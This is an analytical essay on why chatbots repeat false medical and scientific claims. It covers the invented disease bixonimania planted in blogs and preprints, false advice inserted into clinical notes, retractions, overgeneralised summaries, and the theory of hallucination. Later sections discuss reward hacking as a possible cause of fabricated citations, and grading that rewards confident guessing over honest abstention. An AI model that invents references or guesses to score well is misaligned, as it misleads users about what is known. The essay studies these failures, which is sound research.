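Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text travels from the web into a chatbot's answers. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she invented a disease, bixonimania, to follow a claim from its first appearance. The disease supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Even the name should make a doctor suspicious, because "mania" is a term from psychiatry.

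| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team publishes the first of two blog posts about the disease |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The preprint server Preprints.org posts a paper on detecting the disease |
| 6 May 2024 | The server posts a second paper, on a supposed clinical trial |
| November 2024 | The medical journal *Cureus* publishes a genuine study that mentions the disease |
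| March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that study |
| April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment, and the server withdraws the clinical-trial paper |

Both preprints look like ordinary medical papers until one reads them closely. In the April preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), four fictitious authors, led by Lazljiv Izgubljenovic (roughly "the lying loser"), report that software can recognise the disease with 92% accuracy. They call this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". They also thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and name the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder.

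The May preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It reports a stronger effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range for green to red light.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some prompts named the disease, while others only asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They mentioned bixonimania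 only after she ruled out the alternatives and confirmed that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen.

She presents the experiment as a lesson about training data, particularly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Retrieval through web search is a better explanation for the earliest answers. Developers need months to train and release a model, so an assistant available in April 2024 can hardly have learned about a March blog post in training, but it could have found the post online. The blog posts alone may have been enough to produce these answers, since the first preprint appeared only in the last days of April. Later answers could have come from either training or retrieval.

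The position of the warnings in the preprints also matters. The main text of the April preprint states five times that the disease, the patients or the whole paper is fictitious. The abstract gives a prevalence of roughly one in 90,000 people but no such warning. A system that retrieved only the abstract, or the few lines that a search engine displays, would have found a rare disease and no reason to doubt that it exists. The experiment can't distinguish a model that never received the warning from one that received it and ignored it.

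People missed the warnings too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. In one sentence of the discussion, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and added that research on the mechanism was under way. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she gives no figures for how often they did so before and after the paper was published.

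In March 2026, ChatGPT reversed its answer about the disease within days, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Several chatbots began to answer correctly after *Nature* described the hoax in April. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep on 10 April, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

The correction helps users, but the models could by then find articles explaining the hoax, so it doesn't show that they had become better at judging sources. For the same reason, repeating the experiment with bixonimania would reveal little about how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 judges sources.

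The bixonimania demonstration had no control group. The quoted answers show that chatbots can present an invented disease as real, but not how often they do, or that the planted texts caused every answer. Copilot's sentence contains no specific details, and a model might write it in reply to any unfamiliar medical name. Mason and Anand's models confidently described nonexistent things without any planted document. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that the planted texts influenced its answer, but only if the user had not mentioned blue light first.

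A controlled version would need dozens of invented diseases. Some would appear nowhere online, to show how often models accept a name alone. The rest would appear in otherwise similar documents with no warning, a warning in the abstract or a warning deep in the text. Comparing these groups would show whether a warning has any effect and where an author has to put it.

### False advice in a hospital note

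Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet Digital Health*) provide some of the numbers that the bixonimania experiment lacks. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation across clinical notes and social media*, they gave 20 models texts that contained false medical claims. Some were real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Others were health myths from social media, or short invented cases that doctors had checked.

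The models accepted the false claim about 32% of the time overall. They accepted it almost half the time in the discharge notes, but about 9% of the time in the social media posts. OpenAI's GPT models did best. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, did worst, accepting about 64% of the claims.

The comparison only partly supports the conclusion that a model is more likely to accept a claim when it appears in a clinical document, because the claims differed as well as the format. Many social media myths are familiar, and the training text probably contains plenty of rebuttals. Odd advice in a discharge note is new, and may look like one doctor's decision about one patient. A cleaner test would put the same claim in both formats.

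Omar and colleagues came closer to such a test when they reworded the prompts to include different kinds of bad argument. Adding that everybody believes the claim cut acceptance to about 12%, whereas attributing it to an authority raised acceptance slightly, to about 35%. The result for authority fits the bixonimania story, where the false claim came with doctors' titles, a university and a clinical trial.

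The bixonimania papers included statements that they were fake, but nothing in the discharge notes marked the inserted advice as false, so a model needed medical knowledge to recognize the error. It also had to judge whether its task included pointing out the error, since a doctor who asks for a summary of a note wants to know what the note contains. The best answer would report that the note recommends cold milk and add that this is not a suitable treatment. Leaving out the recommendation without comment would avoid spreading it, but would also hide a dangerous error from the doctor, who could correct it.

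### Articles that journals have retracted

A retraction is the clearest warning a journal can attach to a paper, but the text can easily circulate without it. *Cureus* retracted the study of dark circles in a separate notice, sixteen months after publishing the study. Copies of the article made before the retraction don't mention it.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model mentions such warnings. They chose 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online and had either been retracted or raised other serious concerns. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to assess the quality of each article 30 times.

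None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. The model rated 190 of the articles at or close to "internationally excellent" or "world leading". It mostly criticised the other 27 as weak. In five cases it described the topic, but not the article, as controversial.

Zero out of 6,510 sounds more precise than it is, because thirty reports on the same article are not independent. It is safer to count articles. If the model mentioned the problem for 1.4% of such articles, the chance of finding no example among 217 would be

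$$(1-0.014)^{217} \approx 0.05$$

so the true share could plausibly be as high as 1.4%, but hardly much higher. Even at that rate, a researcher who relied on the model to screen a reading list would almost never receive a warning.

Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the 610 answers were positive, including some about a claim that researchers had shown to be false more than ten years earlier.

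This result is harder to interpret because journals retract papers for many reasons, including plagiarism and missing ethical approval, so a claim from a retracted paper can still be true. Models also tend to agree with whatever claim a user asks about, as GPT-5 mini did with the unsupported business hypotheses. Showing whether the retractions made any difference would require the share of positive answers for similar claims from sound papers. If that share were 95%, rather than the same two-thirds, it would show that the model treated the retracted claims as somewhat more doubtful, even though it never mentioned the retractions.

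The quality reports' omission of retractions is a clearer failure, but the model may have lacked access to the notices. Without web search, a model can identify a retraction only if the notice was in its training text and the model links it to the right article. An assistant that opens the publisher's page should do better, because publishers usually display the retraction at the top. The study covers one small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often a current assistant with web search reports the retractions it finds.

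### Limits that disappear in a summary

Most papers contain milder warnings than hoaxes or retracted papers do. A trial report describes what happened to certain people over a certain period, usually in the past tense, such as "patients who took the drug had fewer strokes." If a summary changes this to "the drug reduces strokes", it extends the finding to everybody, including groups that the trial excluded. The finding about the patients may be established while the general claim is still a hypothesis.

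Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, which were mostly about medicine. The newest models, from early 2025, included ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured how often the summaries changed a finding in any of three ways: dropping the words that limit it to a particular group, moving it from the past to the present tense, or turning it into a recommendation.

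Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* gives an example of a small change in wording that overstates a result. The original text said a treatment "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek changed this to "is a safe and effective treatment option". The present tense turns a result about one group of patients into a general claim. "Effective" is also a stronger claim, because a surgeon can perform an operation successfully without making the patient healthier, and "treatment option" sounds like advice. Someone checking the summary for invented facts might well miss these changes.

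DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Meta's open model LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even though they were prompted to be accurate. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*, the Claude models kept closer to the original texts, so overgeneralising is not inevitable when a language model summarises.

Some generalising is reasonable, because researchers run trials to learn about future patients, and many write "statins reduce strokes" in their own conclusions. Human-written summaries are a useful comparison because they show how much skilled people generalise from the same kind of text. Peters and Chin-Yee found an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) and describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely than human ones to contain broad generalisations.

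That description exaggerates the difference, because odds are not probabilities. If a share $p$ of the human summaries contain a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 implies that the share for the models is

$$\frac{4.85\,p}{1-p+4.85\,p}$$

If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, about 55% of the models' summaries would, or 2.7 times the human share. The confidence interval would put the models' share between 43% and 66%. The models would be almost five times as likely to overgeneralise only if people hardly ever did it. A difference between 20% and 55% would still matter to readers. But PsyPost points out that the human summaries were written by experts for other experts. Summaries for the general public, which many people ask chatbots for, may generalise more.

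Live Science reports that models were twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary, though that figure may also be a ratio of odds. The reason is unclear. A general request for accuracy doesn't tell the model to preserve the limits of a finding, and may lead it to write a more definite-sounding summary. Users can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a prompt will help. The study tried only a few prompts, so other wordings may have a different effect.

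Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, even though newer models are generally better at answering questions. A model can know more facts and still write in a smoother, more general style, and tests of short facts wouldn't detect that change. The results only cover models up to early 2025, so the trend is a good reason to repeat the test on Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, but poor evidence of how they would score.

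The harm also depends on how readers interpret the general sentence. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many people they apply to. When a summary leaves out the limits, a cardiologist may supply them from experience, but a patient usually can't.

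### Whose belief it is

An attribution limits a claim differently, by making it a statement about someone's view. "Hawking proposed that black holes emit radiation" is true whether or not they do. A model that drops "Hawking proposed that" turns a report of his view into a claim about black holes. To keep attributions, a model must at least be able to distinguish "somebody believes this" from "this is true".

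Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced a test of that ability, called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, describes the final version and reports results for 24 models. This version has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Each task uses the same 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, in a different kind of question.

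In the task that attracted the most attention, the user writes "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same statement. The model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". In a made-up example, the user writes "I believe that the Sun orbits the Earth. Do I believe that the Sun orbits the Earth?" The correct answer is "yes", whether or not the statement is true, because the user has just said they believe it.

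| Model | Correct when the belief is true (%) | Correct when the belief is false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | over 90 | 14.4 |

All 24 models did worse on false beliefs. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models fail to acknowledge such beliefs and can't reliably tell belief from knowledge and fact. But a model that answers "no" may have understood the distinction and misread the task. Users who state a falsehood far more often want to know whether it is true than whether they believe it. A model that has learned to correct people may answer that question instead, and "no" would then mean "no, the Sun doesn't orbit the Earth."

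DeepSeek R1's score supports this explanation. A model that was simply confused about belief, and chose at random among the three options, would be right about a third of the time. To score as low as 14.4%, a model has to prefer a wrong answer consistently. A model that always answered "is the statement true?" would score close to 100% on true beliefs and close to zero on false ones, and R1 came close to doing so. If R1's accuracy on true beliefs was about 90%, it would have to answer the wrong question about 84% of the time to produce its result, because

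$$1-\frac{14.4}{90} = 0.84$$

The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 34%.

Another KaBLE task provides independent evidence that most errors about the user's beliefs come from a tendency to correct the user. It asks about someone else's belief, as in "James believes that the Sun orbits the Earth. Does James believe that the Sun orbits the Earth?" On false beliefs, the newer models in the study were right about 95% of the time when the believer was another person, but only 62.6% of the time when it was the user. The leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine*, which covers earlier models, shows a similar gap, with 80.7% on third-person tasks and 54.4% on first-person ones. A model that couldn't tell belief from fact should have trouble with the third-person questions too.

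The objection only partly excuses the error. The question was explicit, and a model that answers a different one gives the user false information. If a psychologist asks an assistant to record a patient's beliefs and it leaves out the false ones, the record lacks what the psychologist needed. Suzgun and colleagues are right that the behaviour can do harm, but their test doesn't establish that it is caused by a failure to understand what a belief is.

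Press coverage has made the result harder to interpret. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that the models "failed to correct the false belief", but KaBLE measures almost the opposite fault. A model would get a perfect score on this task by answering "yes, you believe that" every time without correcting anyone, and could score zero by correcting every falsehood. Most users would want an assistant to acknowledge the belief and also point out that it is wrong, but the three fixed options don't allow this.

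A revised test could settle most of the dispute by letting the model answer in its own words and having a grader record separately whether the model reported the user's belief and whether it corrected that belief. The tester could also ask "What did I just tell you that I believe?", which is much harder to mistake for a question about astronomy. If the first-person scores then rose to about the third-person level, misreading of the question would explain nearly all of the gap.

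The third-person task is also more relevant to science, because papers attribute hypotheses to other people, not to the user. A score of 95% suggests that the better models can usually recognise an attribution in a single sentence, but it doesn't show that they keep it when they condense twenty pages into a paragraph. Peters and Chin-Yee's results on limits give some reason to doubt that they do, since a model may well interpret the words "in this sample" correctly and still leave them out.

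KaBLE also tests whether models distinguish believing from knowing. Only true things can be known, so Maria can believe that a drug works when it doesn't, but she can't know it. Suzgun and colleagues found that most models don't apply this rule reliably. Scientific writing depends on similar distinctions, since "showed" commits the writer to a result and "argued" doesn't. A model that treats these verbs as interchangeable could keep the researcher's name and still turn an argument into a finding. KaBLE doesn't test whether models do this when they summarise papers, and its results don't cover models released after 2025.

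## Why training rewards a confident guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong meaning for the abbreviation PGGB.

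"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper whose authors include three OpenAI researchers, explains confident false answers in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses. Models that keep guessing then score higher on the tests developers use to compare them.

### Errors from error-free text

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text. To show that this does not fully explain their false statements, Kalai and colleagues ask whether a model trained on text free of falsehoods would still produce any. They compare writing a statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

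Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones, with sizes $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$. Real text follows a distribution $p$, which gives false statements zero probability. The pretrained model has distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$, is the probability that it generates a false statement.

Anyone can turn this model into a judge of validity by accepting a statement $x$ when $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejecting it otherwise. The judge then takes a test in which half the statements come from real text and half are falsehoods chosen at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share it gets wrong, then

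$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of statements the judge accepts. The term $\delta$ compares how often the model produces statements from that set with how often real text does, so it is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts a falsehood only if the model gives that falsehood a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The falsehood appears in the test with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the left side of the inequality as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability, at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. When $\delta$ is zero, the rejected statements have the same total probability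 in the model as in real text. True statements contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ to the model's total, so falsehoods must make up the rest.

An example shows how close the bound can be. Suppose real text consists of 100 equally common statements, each giving a different person's birthday. With 365 possible dates per person, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays. It spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people, so each has a probability slightly below $1/36{,}400$.

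The judge accepts the 80 learned birthdays and rejects everything else, including 20 true statements, so it gets 10% of the test wrong. The 80 accepted statements have a total probability of 80% in both the model's output and real text, so $\delta$ is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is $2 \times 0.10 - 100/36{,}400$, or about 19.7%, and the actual rate is about 19.9%.

A model that only repeated the 80 birthdays it had learned would make no errors. The bound allows this, because $\delta$ would be 0.2. But pretraining discourages such a model, since the penalty for each statement $x$ in real text is $-\log \hat p(x)$, which is infinite for a true statement to which the model assigns zero probability. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ is not zero, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce its penalty, so $\delta$ should be small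 after pretraining. GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training suggests that $\delta$ can grow again later.

### Facts that appear only once

In the example we knew that the model was missing 20% of the facts. Nobody can count the facts missing from a real training set, but the number of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate. Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text lacks that person's birthday. So about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text should be for people whose birthdays the training text lacks.

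This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing. Since nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, a calibrated pretrained model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors mostly concern people whose birthdays never appear in training. The birthdays that appear once matter only for estimating how many others are missing.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this result for models that generate text without a prompt. They considered arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. If about half of such facts appear only once in the training text, about half of the statements of this kind that a calibrated model generates will be false. Their proof assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is,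 on average, equally likely to be true.

The later theorem adds questions and the option to abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $m$ is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, which is 364 if all the questions ask for birthdays. If $\text{sr}$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. For 1,000 examples it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly $\text{sr}$, so this argument can't give a much higher minimum.

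Some experimental support comes from Miao and Kearns, who varied how many facts were new in simulated training sets and found that hallucination changed as the theory predicts, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026).

The theory does not explain invented references, the fabrications that researchers have counted most thoroughly. Authors publicise their papers, so most titles appear many times in the training text, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter counting is another such case. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. A related reasoning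 model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### Grading that never penalises a guess

Post-training could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

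The alternative is to set a required confidence $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, while still giving 0 for abstaining. The expected score for a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying the expected score by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$, so the expected score is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A guess with $p=0.6$ averages 0.6 points under ordinary grading, but $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ under the new rule, so the model should abstain.

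| Required confidence $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if $p=0.6$ | Expected score if $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The AA-Omniscience index uses the rule for $t=0.5$. Penalties like these are old, and some school exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues propose applying them to the main tests of ability, not only to specialized hallucination tests, and stating the penalty in each question. Without a stated penalty, the question wouldn't indicate how cautious the model should be, and developers would disagree about the right penalty.

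"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests, nine of which give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to grade replies to real user requests. Even there, "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing a hallucination earns 5 or 6.

Ranking models by accuracy can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Its GPT-5-mini model got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on most questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers counted and to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and narrowly overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first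 test had therefore come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025 and earlier. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The net score in the table is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

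| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score without safeguard | Net score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

These figures imply that the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, but also lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

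When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because the safeguard there had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough without the safeguard. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without it, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

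Giving the models a search engine would not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores at least as well as "I don't know" whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

### Raters and reward models

Leaderboards influence which models developers choose, but post-training also rewards certain answers directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer assured answers and do not check the facts, this process rewards the language model for sounding sure.

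The most direct evidence comes from studies of the ratings used in training. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined human preference data that developers use in post-training and found a bias against answers that express uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of quality. Both studies predate the current models, and developers rarely publish their preference data, so these studies are weak evidence of how strong the bias is today.

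*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on earlier research, reports that models used as graders tend to prefer longer answers even when these contain errors, and often accept fluent falsehoods as correct. The preference for length indirectly rewards confident guessing, because it favours an answer with five specific details over one that gives only two and marks the rest as unknown.

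*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether this kind of incentive produces invented references. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. Invented references are a plausible example because a rater who doesn't look them up can't tell them from real ones.

In the main comparison, Naboulsi tested twelve versions of open-weight models from different stages of training, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known reference, a third had only an obscure one, and the rest had none. Post-training raised the share of fabrications from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for references increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in models that were only pretrained. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller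 effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest. The results did not support this, even after he added three more models. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since the post-trained models may have been following the instruction to supply references. The low fabrication rate for pretrained models is also hard to interpret, because such models often continue a question with more text instead of answering it.

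A further experiment trained a preference model only on surface features of references, not on whether they existed. The model scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more references. This shows that a grader who doesn't check references would reward the behaviour, but not that any developer's reward model did. Settling that would require training the same model with different rewards.

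### Features that mark a name as known

Post-training also teaches models to decline some questions, and research at Anthropic suggests how this can fail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a city or a type of question.

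Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in a language model that are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. If the question mentions a familiar name, features that mark the name as known become active and suppress the refusal. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise.

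The researchers then activated the known-name features during the question about Batkin, and the model claimed that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper by other people. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a specific paper of his.

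Together with the argument about facts that appear once, this suggests that models should hallucinate especially often about rare details of famous people. A model may refuse to answer a question about an unfamiliar name, but a celebrity's name suppresses the refusal even when the question is about an obscure fact. Neither group of researchers tested this prediction.

The evidence comes from one small model and a few questions. The method traces activity in a simplified replacement for the model, and the researchers say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence shows one way a false answer can arise, but not what share of hallucinations arise that way, or whether GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 work similarly. It does count against the idea that post-training teaches only guessing, since this model refused by default.

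### Whether some hallucination is unavoidable

Several mathematical results seem to imply that nobody can eliminate hallucination. Some show that, for broad classes of language, any model that generalises beyond its training text either produces some invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends this work to a generator that may keep making mistakes forever, at up to a permitted rate. A higher permitted rate lets the generator handle more collections of languages.

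Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that remain calibrated. They describe a program that answers questions from a database or with a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucination isn't inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

The two positions are compatible because the program avoids errors by giving up breadth. It could not write a biography or discuss a new experiment. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, separates whether hallucination must exist from how often it occurs, which is the more useful distinction for someone choosing a model. A proof that the rate can't be zero is consistent with one false statement in a million. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show that a broad model can also make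 few errors when it abstains often.

### Doubts about the role of benchmarks

The claim about grading has weaker support than the claim about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that most leaderboards favour guessing, and they say that developers optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. That is plausible, and researchers at OpenAI are in a position to know, but they do not measure how much this optimisation affects a model's behaviour.

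*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that changing how benchmarks grade answers would directly affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. Elsewhere, the effect would depend on developers choosing different models or changing their own rewards.

However, the same grading rule does appear in training rewards. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward for short factual questions gives zero to wrong answers and to expressions of uncertainty. In the paper's experiment, Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained, but it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one set after training with a reward that gave uncertainty full credit. This is good evidence that rewards affect guessing, but it doesn't show that public leaderboards determine the rewards.

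Differences between current models also suggest that leaderboards are only part of the cause. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon compete on many of the same benchmarks, but Carbon abstains far more often on AA-Omniscience when it lacks the right answer. If leaderboards left developers little choice, the gap would probably be smaller.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better grading can't solve the problem. On this view, a language model can't detect when its answer lacks a basis in fact, so it can only abstain in situations like those where its training text contained abstentions.

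Kadavath, Farquhar and their colleagues found signals from the models themselves that help predict which answers are wrong, which contradicts the strong form of this claim. The known-name features are another signal, which the model can use to decide whether to answer. But these signals are imperfect, and in the Karpathy example one was wrong. A model that followed the penalty rule perfectly would still give wrong answers if it overestimated its chance of being right.

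### Questions that are not isolated facts

A question about someone's birthday has one right answer, 364 wrong ones, and a standard format for the answer. Most of what people ask an assistant is less clear-cut. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats trivial and dangerous errors as equally bad and leaves out cases where the user's meaning is ambiguous.

Long answers are especially hard to score. The theory can cover them by counting any answer with at least one falsehood as an error. If an answer contains thirty claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. The theory would therefore count about 45% of such answers as errors, although on average only one claim in fifty is false. The penalty rule is also hard to apply, because the best response is usually to leave out or qualify the doubtful claims,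 and a rule that offers only "answer" or "abstain" gives no credit for that.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for scientific questions. A chemist, for example, can often say that one untested compound is more likely to be stable than another. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under this assumption, a model has practically no chance of discovering anything, because any particular unseen statement is almost certainly false.

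They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements, each of which has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, given the training text. When the model generates statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If each candidate a model proposes has a 50% chance of being true, the model produces on average one hallucination for each discovery. If the chance is 20%, it produces four. A model that proposes only candidates that are almost certainly true makes few errors but discovers little of interest.

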